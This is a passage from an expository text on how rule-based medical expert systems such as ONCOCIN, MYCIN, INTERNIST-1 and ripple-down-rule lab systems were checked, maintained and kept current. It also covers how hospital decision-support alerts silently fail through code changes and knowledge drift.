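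A second published table shows how a default can hide this kind of problem. It sets how far to reduce the dose of DTIC, another cancer drug, when a patient's white-cell count is low. One rule gives 25% of the dose for counts from 1.5 up to 2.0 thousand, another gives 50% for a somewhat higher range, and the default is 100%. Neither rule covers counts below 1.5 thousand, so on these rules alone the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. The checker reported no problems with this table. Another part of ONCOCIN may well have postponed treatment for such patients, but checking this table could not establish that.

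The checker also took its list of conditions from the rules. None of the cytoxan rules mentioned kidney function, so the table had no column for it. If the right dose depended on kidney function, the table would need 16 rows, but the checker would report no error in its eight. The checker took the values of each condition from the rules too. The cycle number could be any whole number, but the rules mentioned only 1, so the table distinguished only "1" and "other". If the dose ought to change at the sixth cycle, the checker would not detect the omission, because it treated the sixth cycle like the second.

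A rule checker can therefore find gaps among the conditions that the authors named, but not a condition that they failed to name.

Clinical use exposed faults in ONCOCIN's rules that checks for logical conflicts and gaps could miss. The system at first prompted doctors to justify even tiny departures from its recommended dose. Doctors objected that a slightly different dose might be more convenient for the patient because of pill sizes. The oncologists on the team then specified a range for each drug within which a change was insignificant.

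*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* also mentions formal studies of ONCOCIN's effect on doctors' attitudes, the completeness and accuracy of their records, and the quality of their treatment decisions. Measuring effects like these requires observing doctors and patients, however thoroughly someone has checked the rules.

### The cost of checking every combination

Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024, and twenty give

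$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

Even if a computer lists a million combinations of conditions, an expert can't review that many possible gaps in the rules and decide which ones matter. Forty conditions produce about a trillion combinations, which are difficult even for a computer to list.

Comparing rules in pairs to find conflicts and redundancies takes much less computation than searching for missing rules. A set of $n$ rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 500 rules need only 124,750 comparisons. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, concluded that the search for missing rules becomes intractable when there are many conditions and values. That search was feasible for ONCOCIN because the program's contexts divided the rules into small tables.

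Many knowledge bases do not divide so neatly into tables. Preece and colleagues had two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules determined the same value, so nearly all the rules in each would have ended up in one table.

Because ONCOCIN's checker looked at each small table separately, it could miss faults that appear only when one rule's conclusion feeds into another rule. In *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (1987), Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues describe a later program, CHECK, which also looked for rules that lead back to themselves and conditions that nothing could satisfy. Other programs traced whole chains of rules. In *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (1994), Preece and Shinghal applied one of these, COVER, to five real systems, including one for neurological diagnosis and one that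 Britain's health service used for planning care. They acknowledged that tracing every chain is intractable in the worst case, although it was feasible for these five.

Preece and Shinghal called the results "anomalies" rather than errors. One of two identical rules might be a harmless duplicate, or it might be missing a condition its author meant to include. The program finds the same anomaly either way, so someone who knows the medicine has to work out the cause.

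### Why certainty factors make checking harder

ONCOCIN's checker relied on every condition being definitely true or false, so that exactly one row of the table applied to each patient. MYCIN's conditions could have partial certainty, so several rows could apply at once.

The definitions of the faults also stop working. In MYCIN, it is not an error for one rule to support a diagnosis and another to oppose it, because the program was designed to weigh evidence on both sides. Redundancy becomes more serious. If someone accidentally enters a rule with a certainty factor of 0.4 twice, MYCIN's formula combines the two copies to give 0.64, although the patient's evidence is the same. In ONCOCIN, the duplicate would not have changed the dose. Even subsumption may be deliberate, since an expert might write a more specific rule to add a little weight to a general one.

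Wilkins and Ma (1989), in *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, showed that rules with certainty factors can worsen a system's performance in combination even when each is sound on its own. They called a knowledge base "sociopathic" if every rule in it passes expert review or testing, but removing some rules would improve its performance. One of their example rules treats the combination of surgery and a gram-negative bacterial infection as evidence for *Klebsiella*, with a certainty factor of 0.77. Among 104 cases, the rule applied to 10 of the 23 patients with *Klebsiella* and 8 of the 81 without it.

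The obvious repair is to narrow the rule from surgery to neurosurgery. The rule then applies wrongly to only two patients, but its certainty factor rises to 0.92 because it is more reliable. For those two patients, the other rules must outweigh stronger misleading evidence. Making a rule more accurate can therefore make it more dangerous in the cases where it is still wrong.

Wilkins and Ma used 112 solved cases from MYCIN's library to test the effect of removing rules from a revised set of about 370. After they removed 21 rules, the number of correct diagnoses rose from 73 to 80. They chose which rules to remove using the same 112 cases, so the gain might be smaller with new patients, and they planned further tests on separate cases. They also proved that finding the best subset of rules is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it quickly in large rule sets. A set of 370 rules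 has more than $10^{111}$ subsets, which is too many to try them all.

Most later checking programs excluded certainty factors. According to Preece, in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a Lockheed program called EVA included a limited check of them. It could detect, for example, that the rules might conclude both that a risk was high, with 80% certainty, and that it was low, with 90% certainty.

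### Proving properties of clinical guidelines

Rule checkers search for faults that can occur in rules on any subject, such as contradictions. Researchers later tried to prove properties specific to medicine, which required stating what counts as safe or effective treatment.

In the 1990s, John Fox's group developed PROforma, a language for writing a clinical guideline as a network of tasks, in which plans contain decisions, actions and requests for information. In their book *Safe and Sound* (2000), Fox and Subrata Das combined this approach with safety rules that apply across many guidelines. One rule is to avoid any action that would worsen the harmful side effects of a treatment the patient needs. Another is to take preventive measures when a necessary treatment has a known hazard.

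Fox and Das proved that their underlying logic was sound, meaning that it derives only conclusions that follow from the information in the system. Their safety rules were for preventing errors in new plans, not for auditing old ones, and they depend on the medical facts that people supply. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin can damage the kidneys, so doctors give fluids with it. If the knowledge base records both the danger and the remedy, the prevention rule will add the fluids. If nobody has recorded the danger, the rule does nothing, even though the logic is still sound.

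This improves on MYCIN's treatment of cholera because the authors don't have to write a separate rule about fluids for every disease and drug. They still have to know about each hazard and enter it.

Protocure, a European research project of the early 2000s, applied machine-checked proof to existing guidelines. Its researchers rewrote two guidelines, one on jaundice in newborn babies and one on diabetes, in Asbru, a formal language for medical plans. They then translated these versions into logic for KIV, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. In *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (2006), ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues report that they proved several properties of the two guidelines and found problems, including ambiguous and incomplete passages.

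Some of the benefit came from the translation itself. A doctor can read an ambiguous sentence one way without noticing its other meanings, but someone translating it into a formal language has to choose one. If they choose wrongly, the proof applies to a guideline that the doctors didn't write. KIV could check the steps of the proof, but people had to judge whether the formal version matched the original text.

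The diabetes guideline moves from diet to tablets, then to combinations of tablets, and eventually to insulin. These steps alone do not imply that a patient's blood sugar will return to normal. To prove that the treatment works, the researchers added axioms about how insulin and the various drugs affect the body, and showed that the treatment would have the desired effect if the axioms held. If a patient's body responds to a drug differently, the proof is still valid, but the patient's blood sugar may stay high. Present-day proposals for AI with formal guarantees also depend on a model of the world in this way.

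## The work of writing and revising the knowledge

An oncologist had to fill the gaps that ONCOCIN's checker found, and other corrections to a knowledge base also take experts' time. This affects safety because people leave known errors in place when fixing them takes too much time.

In the 1980s, Harry Pople, the computer scientist on the INTERNIST-1 project, began work on new methods for handling the severity and timing of findings, which the program could not represent. These methods needed far more detailed disease profiles, and few published studies described how an illness develops over time. Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, recalls that Jack Myers, the physician in charge of the knowledge base, said he had already given it ten years and did not have another "person-century" left in his lifetime. Myers and Miller went on to build QMR, which kept the old profiles.

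### The bottleneck

MYCIN's builders called knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Knowledge acquisition means getting what experts know into a program, and *Major Lessons from This Work* divides it into three stages. The team chooses the concepts the rules will use, writes the rules, and then refines them by running cases. Early rules were often too general, and experts could see what was wrong more easily when they looked at a particular patient than when they considered the rules in the abstract.

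The experts also needed help from a "knowledge engineer", a programmer who explained how the program worked and translated their knowledge into rules. MYCIN's builders tried to reduce this dependence by giving experts tools for editing rules themselves, but largely failed. Experts in more complex fields seemed to have less time to spare. The builders also considered having a program read medical journals, but someone would first have had to rewrite the articles in simplified English, which they expected to take as much thought as writing the rules directly.

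Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, cites an estimate by the AI researcher Donald Michie that one of his systems grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. At that rate, MYCIN's 450 rules would have taken more than four years. Its team built and debugged them in two years, or about four rules a week, which Buchanan considered comparable to Michie's rate.

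Several physicians contributed to MYCIN, but only one at a time, the knowledge base "czar", could change the rules. The others sent recommendations to the czar, who decided how to keep the rules consistent. The team had no tool for reconciling experts who used different concepts. Buchanan wrote that, apart from blatant contradictions, the incompatibilities were too subtle for a program or a knowledge engineer to catch.

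A single editor, or "czar," can keep the rules coherent, but every change has to wait for that person. The czar's opinion also settles questions on which specialists disagree, and MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed. Buchanan expected maintaining a large knowledge base to be as difficult as building it.

### A sound rule that spoils an old answer

One reason for the difficulty is that a new rule can change the program's conclusions about patients it already handled correctly. MYCIN ignored any hypothesis with a certainty of 0.2 or less. Suppose it misses a streptococcal infection in patient A because the only rule that applies gives 0.15. The expert notices another finding in A that weakly suggests *Streptococcus* and adds a rule for it with a certainty factor of 0.1. The new rule also raises the certainty of streptococcal infection for patient B, who has the same finding but not the infection.

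| | Patient A (infected) | Patient B (not infected) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty from the old rules | 0.15 | 0.19 (two rules at 0.1) |
| Conclusion before the change | Ignored, wrongly | Ignored, correctly |
| Certainty with the new rule | 0.235 | 0.271 |
| Conclusion after the change | Considered, correctly | Considered, wrongly |

The new rule may be medically sound, and it fixes the case that prompted it. But it causes trouble for B because, as *Major Lessons from This Work* explains, rule writers sometimes chose certainty factors with the threshold in mind. Someone who later adds a rule without knowing this can undo the effect they intended.

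Some of MYCIN's rule writers guarded against such effects by checking existing rules with similar evidence or conclusions before choosing a number for a new one. This is sensible, but each addition takes longer as the knowledge base grows. The alternative is to rerun old cases after every change, which catches the error only if a patient like B is among them.

### Weeks of reading for each disease

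INTERNIST-1's team worked from the published literature, although Myers had a photographic memory and a reputation as one of the best diagnosticians in the United States. A finding could enter a disease profile only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had observed themselves.

Miller describes how a volunteer, usually a senior medical student or a doctor, built a disease profile. The volunteer began with textbooks, then read 50 to 250 journal articles and consulted specialists about inconsistencies. The literature review typically took two to four weeks of full-time work. The profile had 85 findings on average, plus links to eight to ten related diseases. The team then reviewed it in a seminar that Myers led, comparing it with the profiles of similar diseases to find gaps.

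Writing 500 profiles at three weeks each would take one person 1,500 weeks, or roughly 30 years, of full-time work before any revision. By 2010, Miller put the total for building and maintaining the knowledge base at about 50 person-years.

Nunzia Giuse and colleagues tested whether this procedure depended on Myers. They gave clinical experts at seven sites the same 109 articles about perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney, and software that guided them through building a profile. The profiles were very similar. A careful method can therefore make a knowledge base less dependent on one person's judgement, at least about which findings occur in a disease. The experiment did not test whether the experts would have chosen the same articles.

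The team tested each new profile on a textbook case of the disease and then on harder ones, analysing about 2,000 cases over the project's first two decades. If the program missed a confirmed diagnosis, Myers looked for gaps in the knowledge base, but filled them only when published evidence supported the change. This kept the team from adjusting profiles merely to pass a test. Every two or three years they reran all the textbook cases to check that later changes had not caused the program to miss diagnoses it had previously got right. The reruns could still miss new errors that affected only unusual cases, and an error in a textbook case could remain for up to three years.

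Miller estimates that 1% to 3% of the known findings for a typical disease change each year. For 500 profiles with 85 findings each, that would be 425 to 1,275 changes a year. Treatments change much faster. Miller estimates that what doctors consider the best therapy has a half-life of a few years, while the list of findings an untreated disease can cause has a half-life of decades or even centuries. A program that recommends drugs, as MYCIN did, therefore needs far more upkeep than one that only makes diagnoses.

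### The Garvan thyroid reports

GARVAN-ES1, a program at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, went into routine use in 1984. It added comments to thyroid blood test results to help family doctors interpret them, a task as narrow as reading lung-function tests. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it produced about 6,000 interpretations a year and eventually had about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses.

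Its developers kept adding rules while the laboratory was using it. Paul Compton and colleagues reported in 1989 that the program's comments were about 96% accurate when it was introduced and 99.7% accurate about four years later. On 6,000 reports a year, that would reduce the number of wrong comments from 240 to 18. The knowledge base roughly doubled in size over the same period, so the team needed about as much new knowledge to deal with most of the last 4% of reports as it had needed for the first 96%.

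The corrections did not end either. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites the same 1989 account for the observation that there was "always one further important addition" to make, and takes this as evidence that a knowledge base may never reach a final form, even if the medicine it describes stays the same.

By then the rules had become difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen blamed the way experts explain themselves. In their view, experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context in which someone asks.

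For example, a doctor who has diagnosed influenza might point to the high fever if a colleague suggests a cold. If the colleague suggests malaria, the doctor might say that the patient has not been abroad. Both answers are good in context, but neither is a safe general rule for diagnosing influenza. A knowledge engineer who writes either down as a rule will have to keep adding conditions to it.

### Corrections as exceptions

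Compton and Jansen's remedy, ripple-down rules, keeps each justification in the context where the expert gave it. When the program reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert adds an exception to the rule responsible without changing the rule itself. The program stores the case that prompted the exception as a "cornerstone case". The expert has to justify each new exception by choosing at least one feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone case of the rule that went wrong (Richards, 2009, *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*).

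Gaines and Compton give an example from a rebuilt version of the Garvan system. The rules use the thyroid hormone T3, an index of another thyroid hormone (FTI), and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses have code numbers. Here are the rules that matter for the example:

- Start with "no thyroid disorder".
  - Except: if T3 and FTI are low, conclude diagnosis 32.
    - Except: if TSH is also high, conclude diagnosis 11. (Cornerstone: case 25.)

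Case 41 had low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the program concluded diagnosis 11. The expert said that it should have been 15. The program displayed cases 25 and 41 side by side and highlighted the differences. One of them was that the entry "sick" was true for case 41 and false for case 25. The expert chose this difference, which added a further exception under diagnosis 11:

- Except: if "sick" is true, conclude diagnosis 15. (Cornerstone: case 41.)

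Case 25 still gets diagnosis 11, because its "sick" entry is false. The new rule can affect only patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from that particular rule. In MYCIN, by contrast, a new *Streptococcus* rule could change the result for any patient with the right finding, whatever other rules had applied.

When the developers rebuilt the Garvan system in this way, its 650 rules became about 550 simpler ones, and they could add ten rules an hour instead of about two a day. Part of this gain may have come from having already worked out the medical content, but the difference is so large that this probably does not explain all of it.

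The method protects the stored cases but not new patients. Suppose the next patient has low T3, low FTI, high TSH and a "sick" entry of true, but belongs under diagnosis 11. The program would have diagnosed this patient correctly before the correction, but now gets the diagnosis wrong. The expert can add another exception within minutes, but only after noticing the error.

No exception can separate patients who have identical entries but different diagnoses, as with the two pneumonia patients. The expert can add a new item to the vocabulary, gather missing data, or have the program report both diagnoses. With ripple-down rules, adding to the vocabulary takes less work once an expert has recognised the problem.

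### PEIRS and its successors

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, which wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, the laboratory put it into service with about 200 rules. A doctor training in chemical pathology then expanded it to about 2,000. PEIRS provided comments for about 100 of the roughly 500 reports the laboratory issued each day.

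A pathologist was already checking each comment PEIRS produced, and could add a new rule when one was wrong. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed an information system that could not exchange cases and comments with it.

Members of the PEIRS group and some associates founded a company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, to sell the method to other laboratories. The company reports that more than 90 sites use its technology, with over 800 knowledge bases that produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. Compton owns a small share of the company. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and around 10 hours or less in each later year, for a total of at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule.

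Comparing the two minutes with MYCIN's four rules a week would exaggerate the improvement. The two minutes cover only the work done after a pathologist has found a mistaken comment and knows what is wrong with it, whereas Michie's estimate included the search for errors. A comment on a laboratory result is also simpler than a prescription. Still, the figures suggest that a hospital has time to revise thousands of rules if each revision stays local.

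*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which analysed the company's usage logs, found that experts kept revising the knowledge and adding to it over years.

Across the company's customers, more than 80% of these patient-specific reports go out without a person checking them. Laboratories can choose how much to check, and skipping the check makes sense for comments that have long been reliable. But the method depends on experts seeing mistakes. If a wrong comment goes straight to a family doctor, the pathologist may never learn of it and so never write the exception that would correct it.

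Glenn Edwards, one of the developers of PEIRS, looked for a way to make the program flag doubtful comments. Richards describes a version that recorded the permissible values for each interpretation and warned the pathologist when a new case fell outside them. This is a practical attempt to meet the coverage condition, because it can flag an unusual patient even when no rule mentions the unusual value. It also produced pointless checks, such as looking at the "ovulatory" entry for a male patient. The experts had to supply more knowledge to suppress these checks, and someone would then have to maintain that knowledge too.

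Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box AI*, a review of AI for dementia care, present PEIRS as an example to follow because pathologists rather than programmers maintained it. They propose combining expert-written rules with language models, but do not measure how accurately a language model can draft or update such rules. Language models can read journal articles as published, which removes the obstacle that stopped MYCIN's builders. They might therefore save much of the time that INTERNIST-1's volunteers spent reading. They would save less of the work on a system like Garvan's, where the developers had to find out which comments were wrong and correct them without introducing errors into others.

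### Moving rules to another hospital

Hospitals could reduce the work of writing rules by sharing them. In 1989, researchers met at Arden Homestead, a conference centre in New York State, to design a common format. The result, the Arden Syntax, became a published standard in 1992. It divides medical knowledge into Medical Logic Modules, each containing what a computer needs to make a single decision. A module specifies which event should trigger it, which data it uses, how to reach the decision, and what to do next, such as sending a warning to a doctor. It also lists its author and version, so that a hospital can see who wrote it and how old it is.

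The format standardised the logic but not the data, because every hospital stored its records differently. Authors put the parts that depended on the local database inside curly braces. A module that warns about a drug's danger to the kidneys, for example, might contain this line:

`creatinine := read last {local query for blood creatinine};`

One module compares a patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, with a limit. Another hospital can reuse all of the module except the database query in curly braces that retrieves the result, because its database has different names and codes. Programmers at each site had to rewrite every such query, which became known as the "curly braces problem".

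The rewriting takes time and can also introduce errors. Many countries measure creatinine in micromoles per litre, while American laboratories usually report milligrams per decilitre. A limit of 133 in the first unit is about 1.5 in the second. If an American hospital imports a module with a limit of 133 and doesn't convert the units, a patient with severe kidney failure and a creatinine of 6 will not trigger the warning. No error message will appear either, because the module's medical logic and the laboratory's result are both correct.

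Differences in what the data mean are harder to find than differences in units. One hospital may keep all penicillin allergies in a coded list, while another records some of them only in doctors' notes. A query that reads the coded list will run at both hospitals but miss some allergic patients at the second. The experts who approved the module could not have prevented this, because they did not know how the second hospital kept its records. Each hospital therefore has to test an imported module on its own data.

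Newer standards such as FHIR, which defines common formats for exchanging health records, reduce the rewriting, but a hospital still has to match its records to the common format and decide which local codes count as a creatinine result or a penicillin allergy. Ripple-down rules have not removed this work either. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* calls the connection to a laboratory's information system a major issue whenever a laboratory installs the software.

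## Knowledge that goes out of date

A hospital still has to maintain a rule after matching it correctly to its own records, because authored content can become wrong without anyone editing it. This is called knowledge drift, and it breaks the currency condition of the safety argument. Drift can happen when researchers find better treatments, when the patients or the bacteria infecting them change, or when the hospital alters its computer system in a way that stops a medically correct rule from working.

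### New drugs and old advice

MYCIN's builders stopped developing it in late 1978 and kept it running only for demonstrations and student projects. Over the next five years its knowledge became "rapidly outdated", especially on antibiotics, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Drug companies had introduced the third-generation cephalosporins, which work against a broad range of bacteria and are less toxic than older drugs. These antibiotics greatly changed how doctors treated several common infections.

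MYCIN could not recommend a drug that appeared after its builders stopped updating the list. For a patient like Fred Braun, it would have printed gentamicin in 1983 just as it had in the 1970s, although by then good care for some infections included a less toxic drug. A side effect that was reasonable to accept in 1978 could therefore be avoidable harm five years later in a patient with the same condition.

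Studies of clinical guidelines give some idea of how fast this happens. Like a knowledge base, a guideline records what a group of experts recommended at one time. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001) examined 17 guidelines from a US government agency by surveying the original panel members and searching the literature for new evidence. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion about one. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines are outdated after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years, and recommended reassessing guidelines every three years.

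Seventeen guidelines are a small sample, and an outdated guideline is not entirely wrong. AHRQ (2002), the agency that had published them, listed a guideline for withdrawal if new evidence cast doubt on even one key recommendation or made a new recommendation necessary. The subject also mattered, since the guidelines on heart failure, unstable angina and depression were ready for withdrawal while the two on pressure ulcers were still sound.

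A broad knowledge base draws on many sources, so some of it will probably be outdated within a few years. If a system relies on 20 guidelines that age independently, and each has a 90% chance of still being valid after 3.6 years, the chance that all 20 are still valid then is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

*Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between a German guideline's literature search and its publication. A hospital that turned such a guideline into rules on the day it was published would typically start with evidence that was already two years old.

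Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared the strongest recommendations in 11 American heart guidelines with those in the next version of each. Shah and Hasty's summary, *Durability of cardiology practice guidelines varies with level of evidence* (2014), reports that recommendations based on several randomised trials lasted best and those based on expert opinion lasted less well. This matters for expert systems because their builders often relied on specialists' judgement where there were no trials.

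### When the bacteria change

Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without anyone publishing a new finding about it. The change may show up only in a hospital's own laboratory results.

MYCIN recommended gentamicin first for *Pseudomonas* partly because its table listed the drug as 96% likely to work, the same as colistin and polymyxin. Suppose that resistance had spread at Stanford until gentamicin worked against only 80% of samples. MYCIN would have ranked gentamicin below the other two if someone had updated the table. Otherwise, the program would still have recommended gentamicin first, and the drug would have failed against one infection in five instead of one in 25.

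Laboratory tests on the patient's own bacteria would have corrected the mistake, but doctors needed MYCIN's advice most before those results came back.

The Leeds program's stored probabilities could drift in a similar way if family doctors began sending a hospital more patients with non-specific pain.

### Correct rules that stop working

Many hospitals now build expert-written rules into their electronic health records. When a patient's record meets a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and shows the doctor an alert. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigated four faults in such rules at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

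One rule concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the alert suggested one. The rule recognised the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code in the record system changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them. Patients who started the drug later had the new code, but they would not have triggered an alert in their first year anyway. The number of alerts therefore began to fall only after a year, and it fell gradually as new patients replaced old ones. Adam Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day.

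| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | How people found it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | More than three years | By chance, in a demonstration | 9,774 missed alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that were always false | 850 days | From a graph of how often the alert fired | 176,708 missed alerts |
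| All reminders in the system | A software upgrade had an unintended effect | A few days | Users reported it immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for coronary artery disease | An outside service that classified drugs failed after a restart | 19 days | Users reported it almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

Wright and colleagues estimated the effects by comparing the number of alerts with the number expected from normal periods. An alert can fire several times for the same patient, so fewer patients than alerts were affected. The figures do not show how many patients were harmed.

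The lead alert failed because of an editing mistake rather than drift. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking without specifying which values should match, perhaps after opening the wrong rule. Someone later removed them, and the alert started working again in 2011, but nobody recorded either change. The investigators noticed the gap only after the amiodarone discovery prompted them to graph all 201 active alerts. The official change log had no entry for the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so they had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened.

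Users quickly reported faults that produced too many alerts. For example, a two-month-old boy's record showed alerts for a mammogram and a cervical smear, an error any doctor would notice. Faults that removed alerts lasted for years because doctors saw nothing on the screen to report.

### How common the faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software at American hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing reports on the rules' performance. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the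 proportion among all hospitals could be lower.

Brigham and Women's had written its own record system, but commercial systems have similar problems. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, reviewed five years of data on 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. They confirmed four malfunctions, none of which staff or users had noticed, and found nine other odd patterns they could not explain. One of the malfunctioning rules reminded staff to record the height of patients with blood cancers so they could calculate chemotherapy doses. It stopped firing when the hospital discontinued the department listed in the rule.

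Some malfunctions are present from the start rather than caused by drift. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes 68 cases from 14 American sites. In 37, the rule had never worked correctly, and in the other 31 it had worked at first and failed later. In ten cases, someone had introduced a new code or term without updating the rule. The collection depended largely on faults that people had noticed, so it can't show how often each type occurs. An alert failed to appear in 18 cases, but such silent failures are probably more common than that number suggests.

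Hospitals can try to avoid missing new codes by having software update their drug lists automatically, but the software may then add drugs that don't belong. One hospital's alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. It identified such drugs by their ingredients, including varenicline. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the software added it to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) report in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* that one of them found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

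A list that grows automatically can include products the experts never considered, but a hand-written one can omit products they would have wanted. At another medical centre, an alert for monitoring the epilepsy drug carbamazepine missed patients taking a new brand because nobody had added it to the list.

### Why a stale answer looks current

Gentamicin was on MYCIN's list of drugs in both 1978 and 1983, so a check that the recommended drug was on the list would have passed it in either year. MYCIN's output depended only on what the doctor entered about the patient, and those entries didn't change when a new drug came on the market. The doctor would therefore have seen the same drug, dose and explanation whether or not the advice was still good.

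A program that composes its answers freely can also give outdated advice. But an old answer on a closed list can seem more trustworthy than it is because an expert approved it, based on what was known at the time.

An alert system usually shows nothing, which can mean that the patient needs no action or that the rule has failed. One hospital lost all the alerts from an outside service that assessed orders for scans for four days. Nobody complained in that time, although the alerts normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day.

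### Catching drift

An expiry date makes someone review a rule even when nothing seems wrong. But Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001) pointed out in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that a fixed interval can waste effort where knowledge changes slowly and come too late where it changes quickly. *Updating* (2024), advice from Australia's health research council, the NHMRC, therefore recommends a separate review date for each recommendation. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence went further with its COVID-19 guidelines. From March 2020 it kept them under continuous surveillance and updated them in response to triggers, as McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*.

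These reviews can catch outdated medical knowledge, but they would probably have missed the amiodarone fault. Patients on the drug still needed thyroid tests, so an expert reading the rule would have approved it. Someone also has to decide whether the program should keep using an expired rule, which may give outdated advice, or withdraw it, which may deprive some patients of advice that is still correct.

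Naming an owner makes one person responsible for acting on changes, but that person may be away. Staff at one hospital had to switch on an influenza vaccination alert each year, and in two separate years it stayed off because the person responsible was on leave. Staff at the Oregon hospital also forgot to switch on an influenza alert for two of the five winters studied. Wright and colleagues recommended that the people who change drug codes tell everyone who maintains rules, and that software show which rules a code change will affect. These measures would have directly addressed the amiodarone fault.

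Regression tests rerun stored cases after every change to check that the old rules still work. A stored case of a two-year-old without a lead test would have revealed the two extra conditions immediately. But a stored case of an amiodarone patient with the old code 40 would have kept triggering the thyroid alert, so the test would have missed the fault. To catch it, testers would have had to order the drug again in the live system so that the test patient got the new code. Wright and colleagues report that some hospitals prohibit testing in the live system.

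Hospitals can also monitor how often each rule fires. Automatic monitoring caught the four-day loss of scan alerts when the count dropped to zero. Gradual changes are harder to detect. The amiodarone alert still fired 23,519 times during the fault, about 71% of the expected number, and the count did not drop in the first year.

Kassakian and colleagues tested a statistical method for spotting unusual firing rates. Among rules suitable for the method, it flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious patterns that a reviewer had found by eye, but it also flagged 44 other rules. Those 44 counted as false alarms because the reviewer had seen nothing wrong with them, although nobody investigated each one. A hospital using the method would have to spend time on many harmless changes to find a few faults.

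Firing rates also don't reveal whether a rule's medical knowledge is out of date. MYCIN could have recommended gentamicin equally often in 1978 and 1983, even if the advice had become outdated in between. And a rule that has been wrong from the start has no normal rate to compare with. Reading patients' charts can help with such faults. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* reports that researchers found eight malfunctions in a trial of a single alert for people with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and traced their causes mainly through chart review and doctors' feedback.

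Feedback works best when a fault annoys people. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (Ferro, Tobias and colleagues, 2026) describes a new alert at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that fired 1,866 times in five days and that doctors dismissed 91% of the time. The hospital removed it within ten days. The review still found gaps in testing and monitoring, even though the hospital had well-established procedures for managing alerts.

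### Systems that learn from data

Systems that learn from patient records go out of date for the same reasons. A model that has learned to recognise amiodarone by code 40 may miss the drug in patients whose records use code 7099. Retraining on recent records can correct this, and can also detect growing resistance to an antibiotic before an expert notices it. Retraining still requires reliable records of what happened to the patients.

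New treatments are harder for a model that learns only from past prescriptions, because it has no examples of a drug that has just come on the market. A specialist can write a rule for the drug as soon as the trial results are available. The specialist can also change one rule without changing the others. Retraining, however, can change the model's answers for many patients, so the hospital has to retest the model on cases it used to get right.

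## The people who enter the data and act on the advice

Advice from an up-to-date program can still harm a patient if the doctor enters a wrong finding or misuses the answer. These are failures of the use condition. The people who write a knowledge base can make them less likely but can't rule them out.

### One patient, different entries

Some wrong entries are slips, like recording an allergy to penicillamine instead of penicillin. Others come from disagreement about what a doctor sees or feels. Guarding, for example, is a tensing of the abdominal muscles when someone presses on them. Suppose a patient must have either appendicitis or non-specific pain, the two are equally likely, and guarding occurs in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. A Bayesian program will calculate an 80% probability of appendicitis if the doctor records guarding and 20% if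 the doctor records its absence. Two doctors who examine the same patient and disagree about guarding will therefore get opposite advice, and the program has no way to check which of them was right.

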